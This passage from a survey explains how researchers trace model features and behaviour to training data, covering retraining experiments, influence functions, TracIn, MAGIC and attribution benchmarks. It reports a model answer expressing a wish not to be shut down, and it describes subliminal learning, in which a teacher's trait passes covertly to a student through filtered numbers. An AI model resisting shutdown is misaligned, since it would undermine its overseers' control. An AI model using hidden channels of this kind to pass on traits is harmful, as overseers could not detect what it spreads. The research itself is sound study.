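Further edits can narrow down the explanation. In the earlier example, the bridge feature scored 0.62 with the forty thousand pages about the bridge and 0.15 without them. Suppose that deleting forty thousand random pages instead gives 0.61, so the drop isn't mainly due to having less text. Suppose also that keeping the bridge pages but replacing the bridge's name with an invented one gives 0.50. Renaming lowers the score by 0.12, and the remaining 0.35 depends on something that the deletion removed and the renaming kept, such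 as descriptions of the towers, cables and fog. But this split depends on the order of the edits, because removing the descriptions first would give different shares if the name has a larger effect without them. The invented name is also new training data and has its own effects on the model.

Researchers often replace text rather than delete it, to keep the length of training the same. The measured effect then includes the effect of removing the old text as well as that of adding the new. The removal matters little when the old text is a small random sample of the web, but it could matter a lot when researchers replace a tenth of the corpus with code.

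### Many experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten experiments in one training run to reduce the compute needed for retraining. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, 1.8% of which they had modified. They compared the result with the original OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the modifications.

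The experiments measured behaviour rather than internal features. In one, the researchers inserted the answers to benchmark questions into the training data. Repeating the answers 4 times gave the model an advantage of about one percentage point on those questions, and repeating them 144 times gave it 19 points. In another, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although its training data contained no exact copies of them. So deleting every exact copy of a text may not stop a model from reproducing it.

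Experiments can be combined in one training run only if they are independent, meaning that the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever others are in the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by briefly continuing training from a checkpoint, with about 1% of the data taken from a single experiment, and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interactions among their experiments, although the test was unsuitable for the one on word-for-word memorisation. The same test did detect interactions between ordinary benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 points. A short test from a late checkpoint could still miss interactions that develop slowly.

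An intervention can lose the benefits of randomisation if it depends on the model's progress. In one of the experiments, an algorithm checked every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned a set of invented facts, and adjusted how often they appeared in the data that followed. This kept learning close to the planned course, and the model eventually answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly. But because the algorithm added more mentions when the model was behind, comparing stretches of training by their number of mentions could make repetition look harmful.

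A similar design could test Merullo and colleagues' threshold. Suppose researchers invent 200 landmarks, choose 100 at random, and mention those 4,000 times each and the others 400 times each. If a linear representation forms for 70 of the frequent landmarks and 30 of the rare ones, the difference of 40 percentage points has a standard error of about 6.5. Frequency would then have caused the difference in that run. This assumes that the invented landmarks don't affect each other. If the model learns one general representation of landmarks from the frequent ones and uses it for the rare ones, the comparison will underestimate the effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments concern similar behaviour. That caution would usually apply to experiments on rival sources of one feature.

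### Random inclusion and regression

When researchers don't know which examples to suspect, they can vary many at once. They draw a random subset of the training data, train a model on it, record the outcome, and repeat this many times. They then fit a regression such as

predicted outcome = b + θ₁B₁ + θ₂B₂ + … + θₙBₙ,

where Bᵢ is again 1 if example i was included and 0 if not. The coefficient θᵢ estimates how much including the example changes the outcome on average. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas and colleagues applied this method to CIFAR-10, with half of the training images in each subset. The outcome was the margin by which a network preferred the correct class of a given photograph. For new subsets, the predictions agreed almost perfectly with the average margin of 100 networks trained on the same subset.

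That result is surprising, because training a network is far from linear. But it covers only subsets drawn the same way as those used to fit the regression. Suppose a feature forms whenever a corpus contains at least one of two copies of an article, and each copy has a 50% chance of inclusion. If 1 means the feature forms and 0 means it doesn't, the true values for corpora with zero, one and two copies are 0, 1 and 1. The regression gives each copy a coefficient of 0.5 and predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. With a 90% chance of inclusion, both coefficients fall to 0.1, because when one copy is left out, the other is usually still present.

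Because inclusion is random, the coefficients can be read as average causal effects even if the true relation isn't linear. Predicting the outcome for a particular corpus, however, requires the relation to be roughly linear. A random half of a corpus almost never excludes every page about the bridge, so the regression would have to extrapolate to predict the outcome for a corpus with no such pages.

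*DsDm* (2024) explains that regression approaches the true coefficients as the number of training runs grows, but that collecting the runs takes a lot of computation. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 runs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the results equally well, so the effects of individual examples can't be determined without a further assumption, such as that most of them are zero. Grouping the examples avoids this problem. Suppose researchers divide the corpus into 100 groups, flip a coin to decide whether to include each group in each of 1,000 runs, and measure the bridge score. If the scores of runs with the same groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of each group's effect is about 0.006. Every run helps to estimate all 100 effects, whereas separate experiments would have to share the runs between them.

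### The order of training as an experiment

Laboratories usually shuffle their data before training, so chance determines which texts a model has been trained on by a given checkpoint. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this natural experiment to measure how much training on a text improves a model's prediction of that text.

They adapted difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. It compares texts from one stretch of training with held-out texts that the model never reads, before and after that stretch:

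effect = (trained after − trained before) − (held-out after − held-out before).

Suppose the average log probability of the trained texts rises from −500 to −470, while that of the held-out texts rises from −520 to −502. The model improved by 30 on the trained texts and by 18 on the held-out texts, so training on the first group accounts for the extra 12. Comparing the two groups only after training would give a difference of 32, but 20 of that existed before training because the trained texts happened to be easier to predict.

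The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the trained texts would have improved as much as the held-out texts if the model had not trained on them. It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that a text has no effect before the model reads it. Putting the training texts in random order makes both assumptions plausible. If a laboratory saves its best text for the end, that text may follow a different trend from the held-out sample even if the model never trains on it. Duplicates are also a problem, because an earlier copy would already have raised the "before" value. Lesci and colleagues therefore chose models trained on a corpus without duplicates.

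The study used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. It evaluated them on 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training. Training on a group of texts had a larger immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate was high, but much of that effect had faded by the end of the first pass through the data. At that point, the texts used last had the strongest effect. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting effect. The results apply to groups of texts used at about the same time, and the method cannot estimate the effect of a single text.

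This design is harder to apply to internal representations. Every text has its own log probability, so texts the model was not trained on can serve as controls. The bridge feature is a property of the whole model, so there is no untrained copy of it in the same model to compare against. Many separate features, each with its own texts, could provide the comparison. But subtracting the improvement on held-out texts removes whatever the model learned that also helps with new text. That is sensible for measuring memorisation, but it would also remove a general representation of bridges.

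A random order also varies a fact's total count too little to test the effect of frequency. If a relation is expected to occur 1,000 times by a certain checkpoint, the actual count typically differs by about 32, or 3%, though by more if mentions cluster in a few documents. So the shuffle can show how recent training data affects a model, but it can hardly show what would happen if a fact were ten times as common.

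### A preference that spreads through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data seem unrelated to the outcome, unlike in the experiments described so far. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out answers that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named that animal more often when asked for its favourite. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), code and reasoning traces also transmitted traits, and the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number sequences.

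The relevant comparison is between numbers from a teacher with the preference and numbers from the same teacher without it, and the two sets look alike to a reader.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences per dataset, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a change to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions that change can have. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned.

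The 1.0% is well below the starting value, which suggests that training on numbers can change answers about animals whatever the teacher prefers. The original model is therefore an incomplete control, and a student trained on another teacher's numbers would be a better one.

The effect also depended on the instructions placed before each question. A student trained with a rank-8 LoRA on examples that began with "You are ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the questions began the same way, but in only 0.9% when they began with Qwen's default instructions. Testing only with the default instructions would therefore have missed the effect. For students trained with the default instructions, Nief and colleagues also found that applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in those instructions recovered most of the effect.

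Further edits show which property of the numbers matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the effect, so how often each number occurs cannot alone explain it. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues removed the effect by excluding from training only the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

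Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by shared initialisation, that is, by teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a teacher differs from the original model by a small change Δ in its weights, and J is the matrix that turns small weight changes into changes in the predicted numbers. The teacher's predictions then differ by JΔ. If the student starts from the original weights and takes one gradient step to reduce its squared error, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's change is

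Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, including in its taste in animals.

The same weights may have different roles in a student with a different initialisation. For example, one weight in the teacher might raise the probability of both "cat" and the digit 7. In the student, the same weight might raise the probability of "cat" but lower that of 7, so training the student to copy a teacher that produces more sevens would make "cat" less likely.

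Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that shared initialisation is required. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the initial weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture, and reports that teacher and student need not share any of them. It also reports that LoRA is unnecessary, contrary to Nief and colleagues' account. One sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, so the newer result counts for more on this point if others can reproduce it. Shared weights could still make transfer much more likely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, so the same file of numbers can change the preferences of some students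 but not others.

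## How is influence estimated without retraining?

Retraining a model once for every page in its corpus would take millions of training runs. Influence functions replace those runs with a calculation on the trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

The calculation needs the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian is a square table of how each slope changes when each weight changes, so it describes the curvature of the loss.

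Suppose training has found the weights W that minimise the average loss over n examples, where all the slopes are zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε × loss on z.

The extra term has its own gradient at W, written g(z), so W is no longer the minimum. The weights have to move by some amount ΔW until the slopes cancel again. For a small move, the slopes of the average loss become H ΔW, where H is the Hessian, so

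H ΔW + ε g(z) ≈ 0, which gives ΔW ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z).

A number φ computed from the weights then changes by the dot product of its own gradient with ΔW. Per unit of ε, this is the influence of z on φ:

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ g(z).

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so deleting it corresponds to ε = −1/n. Barez and colleagues give a rigorous version of this derivation, which requires H to be invertible. The derivation allows φ to be something other than a loss, such as the score of an internal feature, but most published work uses the loss on a test example.

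Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a simple example. The model has a single weight W, the estimate, and the loss on a number x is ½(W − x)², which has slope W − x and curvature 1. Training puts W at 4, where the slope for the 10 is −6, so the influence of the 10 on W is 6. Deleting the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the predicted change in W is −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

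The gap arises because deleting the 10 also removes the curvature it contributed. Three quarters of the curvature remains, so the actual change is −1.5 / 0.75 = −2. The formula keeps the original curvature, so it is accurate only for small changes in an example's weight. Lowering the weight of the 10 from 1 to 0.9 changes W by −0.154, and the formula predicts −0.150.

For the mean of n numbers, the predicted change from deleting one number is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the error hardly matters when n is a million. But for a group of k numbers, the separate predictions add up to only (n − k)/n of the true change. Deleting both the 3 and the 10 changes the mean by −2.5, while their predictions add up to −1.25.

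### The same score in both directions

If φ is the loss on a test example z′, and training uses the same kind of loss, the formula becomes

influence = −g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z).

The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping z and z′ leaves the score unchanged. In the example, the slopes at W = 4 are −6 for the 10 and −3 for a new number, 7, which gives a score of −18 in either order. More weight on the 10 would lower the loss on 7 at the same rate as more weight on the 7 would lower the loss on 10, even though the 7 was never in the training data.

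The score alone therefore doesn't show which example the model trained on, or which one affected the other. Its causal interpretation comes from the intervention it is meant to describe, in which we change the weight of one example, train the model, and measure the loss on the other. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes such an intervention as adding a copy of a training example to the dataset and asking how the trained weights would change. The −18 applies to two such interventions, since either example can be the one whose weight changes while the loss is measured on the other.

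The two answers agree only for tiny changes in weight. Adding a second 10 to the four numbers moves the mean to 5.2 and lowers the loss on 7 by 2.88. Adding a 7 instead moves the mean to 4.6 and lowers the loss on 10 by 3.42. The formula predicts a drop of 4.5 in both cases. The symmetry also disappears when φ is something other than the training loss, such as the score of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the two gradients then come from different functions.

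### Networks that are not at a minimum

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and that the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. Because the formula divides by the curvature, it divides by zero in flat directions and reverses the sign of the predicted movement where the curvature is negative. Critics have concluded that influence functions cannot predict the effect of removing training data when a network's loss is non-convex, meaning that it does not form a single bowl. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies that support them, in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data.

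Researchers usually repair the formula by replacing H with G + λI. G is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and the damping term λ adds a small positive curvature in every direction. In 2022 Bae and colleagues examined what the repaired formula estimates. Barez and colleagues explain their answer, the proximal Bregman response. Starting from the finished weights, one looks for new weights that minimise the sum of three terms:

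- a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training set
- ε times the loss on example z
- a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the finished weights.

When ε is zero, the trained weights minimise this sum, even if training stopped early. The repaired formula gives the exact rate at which the solution moves as ε increases from zero. Bae and colleagues also solved the problem numerically and found that influence estimates agreed well with the numerical solutions.

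So poor agreement with retraining may arise because the method estimates a different quantity, rather than because it approximates badly. But that quantity is local. It describes a small adjustment to a finished model that keeps its other outputs nearly unchanged. Suppose the bridge feature formed early in training because of a few hundred pages, and the model now relies on it for many other texts. Reweighting those pages now might hardly affect the feature, even if it would never have formed without them.

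The damping also affects the influence estimates. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, the original formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000. Damping with λ = 0.01 reduces that factor to about 91, so flat directions count for much less. Two researchers who choose different values of λ may therefore rank the same pages differently.

### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian or G has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the calculation feasible by ignoring curvature between weights in different layers and approximating each layer's matrix with two much smaller ones.

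The second step works because the gradient for the connection from input i to output j is the product hᵢδⱼ, where hᵢ is the activation of input i and δⱼ is the gradient at output j. The layer's curvature table contains averages of hᵢhₖδⱼδₗ. K-FAC replaces each of these with the average of hᵢhₖ times the average of δⱼδₗ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion, and the two can be inverted separately.

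This is accurate if activations and gradients are unrelated. Suppose instead that h² and δ² are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the rest. The average of their product is 2, but the product of their averages is 1, so K-FAC estimates half the true curvature and, without damping, twice the true influence. EK-FAC, an eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from the data. Fitting the curvature takes one pass over the training data for K-FAC and two for EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the correction in their tests and used plain K-FAC.

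Even with these savings, scoring a corpus requires the gradient of every candidate example, but Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. One of the answers it studied expressed a wish not to be shut down. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked texts shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they shared themes such as survival. Retraining models of that size to check the rankings would have been too expensive, so the effects of removing the texts may not follow the pattern in these estimates.

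TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, approximates the network as a linear model around its trained weights, which makes the effect of removing an example much easier to calculate. It also compresses each gradient by random projection, replacing a billion numbers with perhaps a few thousand random combinations of them. Projection preserves dot products only approximately. With 4,096 combinations, the typical error for two nearly perpendicular gradients is about 1.6% of the product of their lengths, which can still hide a weak influence. TRAK averages over several trained models to reduce noise from the random seed, so the computation it needs grows with the number of models as well as the number of examples.

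### Following the gradients through training

The methods so far look only at finished models. Gradient tracing, or TracIn, uses the training run itself. If a step of gradient descent with learning rate η uses example z, the loss on a test example z′ changes by approximately

−η g(z′) · g(z),

with both gradients taken at the weights of that moment. TracIn adds up these products, with the sign reversed, so that a positive total means z lowered the test loss. In practice it uses only a few saved checkpoints. If the learning rates at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the dot products are 2, −1 and 5, the total is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. No Hessian is needed, but someone must have saved the checkpoints, and every example needs a gradient at each one.

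TracIn assumes that each update's effect lasts unchanged until the end of training, but later updates can erase it. For example, with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each further step shrinks an earlier displacement of the weights to 90% of its size. After 50 steps only about 0.5% of the displacement remains, but TracIn would still count all of it.

Unrolled training includes these later changes. For plain gradient descent, a small displacement d of the weights becomes (I − ηH)d after the next step, where H is now the Hessian for that step's batch. The influence of an example on the final measurement is then

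−Σ ηₜ ∇φ · (I − ηH)₍T−1₎ ⋯ (I − ηH)₍t+1₎ gₜ(z),

where the sum runs over the steps t whose batch contained z, and T is the number of steps. The subscripts show the step at which each factor is taken, while ∇φ belongs to the finished model. This formula needs no minimum and no inverse. It is also no longer symmetric, because the example's gradient comes from the middle of training and the measurement's from the end. A page that never appeared in a batch has no influence at all.

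SOURCE, a method from 2024, approximates this sum, while MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates it exactly. MAGIC starts from the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final weights and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it records how much the weighting of that batch contributed, then computes the gradient with respect to the weights one step earlier. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so MAGIC stores a few and recomputes the others.

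Each measurement made this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test image from CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. With many test images, MAGIC becomes the slower method, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of images while the other two take barely any longer. A feature score averaged over a hundred sentences is still a single number, so it would need only one backward calculation.

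MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Standard training procedures often aren't smooth, and adapting one can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the analysis from there is often enough. As with branching from a checkpoint, this leaves out any influence of the earlier data.

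### Comparing predictions with retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an influence method predicts the results of retraining. It is named after datamodels, the regressions on random subsets described in the last section. Computing it takes four steps.

1. Draw random subsets of the training data to remove, each of the same size.
2. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the change in φ.
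3. Predict each change by adding up the estimated influences of the removed examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, and average it over the test examples.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than chance. Some of the difference may arise because the experiments fixed the seed, while methods such as TRAK aim to predict the average over seeds.

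A follow-up, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), repeated the exact calculation for 500 test examples in each of two settings. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 excerpts from children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both levels. These are the strongest results so far, but the language-model results from both studies cover only fine-tuning, so they don't show that one can predict how data shaped a large model during pretraining.

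Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation. One backward calculation can measure any weighted combination of test examples, so they measured 100 well-chosen combinations and used the results to estimate the influences on all 500 examples. The best LDS with 1% removed fell to 0.45 for images and 0.55 for stories. The method that reproduced the full table of influences most accurately was not the best at predicting retraining. On CIFAR-10, it had a relative error of 0.16 and an LDS of 0.34, while the method with the best LDS, 0.45, had a relative error of 0.78. A few test examples with very large influences dominate the total error, but the LDS weights every test example equally.

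A method can get a high linear datamodeling score (LDS) without predicting the size of a change correctly, because LDS compares only ranks. If the true changes for three subsets are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 get a perfect score. Ilyas and Engstrom's plots show that MAGIC also gets the size of the change nearly right, whereas the estimates from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

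The other gap concerns which sets of data the test removes. Removing a random 1% of a corpus takes out only about 1% of its bridge pages, so the LDS, like the datamodel regressions, provides no evidence about a corpus without any. MAGIC's accuracy declines as the removed share grows, as the example with the mean suggests. Studies also remove different shares, which can make their scores hard to compare. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, uses subsets that leave out half of the training text.

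Adding up scores can also be inaccurate when examples overlap. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the sum can overcount near-duplicates. If adding one copy of a new article would raise a feature's score by 0.1, the sum for twenty copies is 2, even though the first few may produce nearly all of the effect. For redundant copies already in the corpus, the sum can instead be too low.

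### Removing the top-ranked examples

A more targeted test is to remove the examples with the highest estimated influence, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained without the same number of random examples. This tests whether the removed examples matter as a group. It doesn't show whether they are ranked correctly within the group, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

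The tail-patch score is a substitute that takes less compute than retraining. To calculate it, researchers train the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and measure how much more probable the output in question becomes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this score and checks it against full retraining. The check is necessary because more training on a text can have an effect even if the model would have learned the same thing without it.

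Researchers can also design the training data so that they know the source of a behaviour. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on documents containing invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents. The researchers then measured recall, the share of the N documents about a fact that appeared among the N documents the attribution method ranked highest.

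With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues trace much of this to individual tokens. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p. This factor is only 0.01 when p is 0.99, compared with 0.5 when p is 0.5. By the end of training, the tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore have almost no gradient, and averaging over the whole document dilutes the little that remains. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(p / (1 − p)), which removes the factor, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with fifty documents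 per fact, each change alone raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to about a third, and both together raised it to 1.00.

The original scores may have been correct despite the low recall before these changes, since any one of fifty redundant documents may have almost no influence, while the recall test measures whether a method finds the whole group. But the new loss seems to capture more than resemblance to the query. On another collection of facts, it improved the results of removal and retraining for all three methods tested, by up to 4.9 times.

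Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar test on pretraining, using GPT-2-type models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full corpus and another, starting from the same initial weights, on the corpus without a certain fact or grammatical construction. They then estimated which training sentences influenced the first model to prefer, say, "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction. The estimates may be wrong, or sentences without the fact or construction may have influenced the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Misra and Mahowald in which models learned phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, after the researchers had removed every direct example.

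### DATE-LM

Researchers can also judge attribution methods by their practical use. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares them with simpler methods on three tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and finding the source of facts.

For the second task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless examples included safe refusals of dangerous requests. For the third task, they changed names in the training texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words would help less. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The unsafe-example scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the fact scores are the share of supporting texts ranked in the top 50.

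| Method | Unsafe examples, Pythia | Unsafe examples among refusals, Pythia | Facts, Pythia | Facts, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | – | – | 0.305 | 0.236 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.376 | 0.552 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.493 | 0.584 |
| LESS (also based on gradients) | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.313 | 0.465 | 0.485 |
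| Safety classifier (WildGuard) | 0.827 | 0.817 | – | – |

The gradient methods were better than word matching at finding facts, but they often misclassified refusals as unsafe text. A classifier that uses no information about the model was much better at telling the two apart, but it would also flag unsafe text that the model had never trained on or that had made no difference to it. In a separate retraining test, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the model safer.

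Attribution helped less with choosing pretraining data. After brief further training from an early checkpoint, average accuracy on seven tests was 46.7% with randomly chosen data, 47.6% with data chosen by gradient similarity and 47.7% with data chosen by a classifier of educational value. From a later checkpoint, the respective figures were 49.8%, 50.3% and 50.6%. Gradient similarity needed about eleven times as much computation as random choice.

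When Jiao and colleagues used gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 58.4%, compared with 60.2% for randomly chosen data. Choosing by a weighted similarity of activations gave 62.4%. No method was best at every task, and a method's usefulness for one of these tasks is weak evidence that it measures causal effects correctly.

### Retrieval

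BM25, the word-matching method in the table, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It did well throughout Yu and colleagues' experiments because the invented function names appeared in both the questions and the documents. BM25 is therefore a good way to find texts about a fact, but it doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents even if the model had failed to learn the fact.

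Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a verbatim matching tool that can search trillions of tokens. It takes a model's answer and finds the longest passages in it that also occur word for word in the training corpus. A long match is good evidence that the text was available to the model. If the passage is unusual, the match is also good evidence that the model memorised some version of it. But a match doesn't show which of several copies influenced the answer, or whether the model would have written a common phrase anyway.

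Retrieval methods can also find training examples by comparing internal representations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which attributes its output to words in the input, human-readable concepts and training data. The concepts are part of the model's computation, so researchers can raise or lower one and observe the effect on the output. For training data, the paper describes retrieving similar examples. Retrieval does not change the training, so similarity alone cannot show that the model would have behaved differently without those examples.

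Influence estimates can identify training texts on a different subject from the model's output. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the influential training texts is about a singer's career, so a search by subject would have missed it, but it alternates English sentences with clumsy Chinese translations. Such texts plausibly taught the model to translate, and removing them as a group and retraining would test that.

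## How are training examples traced to one internal feature?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied the influence formula to a φ that measures a single attention head instead of the loss on a test example. They ranked training texts by their influence on the head and retrained the models to check the ranking. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and provides information that induction heads depend on.

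### From one head to a ranking of texts

The method starts by finding an attention head and the period of training in which it forms. The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, by the published recipe, but saved checkpoints more often. In each model they selected the strongest induction head. Its induction score stays near 0.1 at first, then climbs steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 text samples from training steps 1,000 to 1,999, and only those.

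The probe function, φ, uses sequences of random tokens that repeat. At each token that has occurred before, the researchers calculated how much the attention head directly raises the score of the token that followed it last time. This direct contribution is the dot product of the head's output vector and the vector for that following token. If the head outputs (0.5, 0.2) and the token's vector is (2, 1), the contribution is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. φ adds up these contributions within each sequence and averages the totals over many sequences. A simpler probe function measured only where the head attends, but a head can attend to the right place without copying what it finds there. The ranking from this simpler function worked less well in retraining.

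The researchers then applied the influence formula to only the head's own weights, using EK-FAC for the curvature. In the smallest model, the head has about 16,000 of the 14 million weights. A text gets a high score if counting it more heavily in training would change the head's weights in a way that makes the head copy more strongly.

The top-ranked texts were very repetitive. They included LaTeX, database rows, program code, XML files with recurring long encoded strings, and a sample consisting of "Aczg" repeated. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

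### Deleting and duplicating the top-ranked texts

To test the ranking, Chen and colleagues repeated the training with the same seed, data order and settings. In the deletion runs, they discarded the gradients of the top-ranked samples, which made up at most 10% of the window. In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies of top-ranked samples at one early step. These copies amounted to about 12% of the window for the largest model's induction head and roughly 10% or less in the other cases. In control runs, they deleted or inserted the same number of random samples.

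Deleting the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the head, while deleting random ones made almost no difference. Duplicating the top-ranked samples made the head form sooner than inserting random samples did. These results held for both kinds of head and all four model sizes.

The researchers used a stricter control to test whether any repetitive text would have as large an effect. They inserted samples that matched the top-ranked ones in repeated two- and three-token phrases, entropy and source type. The top-ranked samples still had a larger effect, so the ranking contains information beyond these simple statistics.

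To check that the induction score reflects what the head does, they also set the head's output to zero and measured how far the score of the correct next token fell. Across training runs, this drop followed the same pattern as the induction score. The retraining therefore confirms an effect on the internal structure itself. This is rare in the field, where most studies rank texts by an internal quantity but check the ranking on the model's answers.

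The researchers also tested which property of the texts matters. They gave a language model the 2,000 top-ranked samples from the smallest model. The language model described the samples' patterns and wrote programs to generate new text with the same structure. The researchers inserted this synthetic text while the heads were forming and measured the induction score at the end of the window.

| Model | Without synthetic text | With synthetic text | Relative change |
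|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

The absolute gain was about 0.05 in every model. Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own top-ranked texts raised that model's score by only 2.6%. The synthetic text keeps the structure of the originals but not their subject matter, so the results suggest the structure is enough to speed up the head's formation. But the comparison gives one score per condition and no measure of variation between seeds, so it is hard to judge the difference between 9.8% and 2.6%.

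Variety in the inserted text also seems to matter. In further runs with the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than natural top-ranked text when the researchers inserted up to 50,000 samples, but worse when they inserted 100,000. They suggest that a model eventually learns all it can from a finite set of patterns.

### Are the top-ranked texts necessary?

Models trained without the top-ranked samples eventually reached induction scores similar to those of models trained with duplicates of them. The samples therefore affected when the head formed but had little effect on its final strength. This is a weaker claim than that of Chen and colleagues, who interpret the deletion runs as evidence that the samples are necessary for the head to develop.

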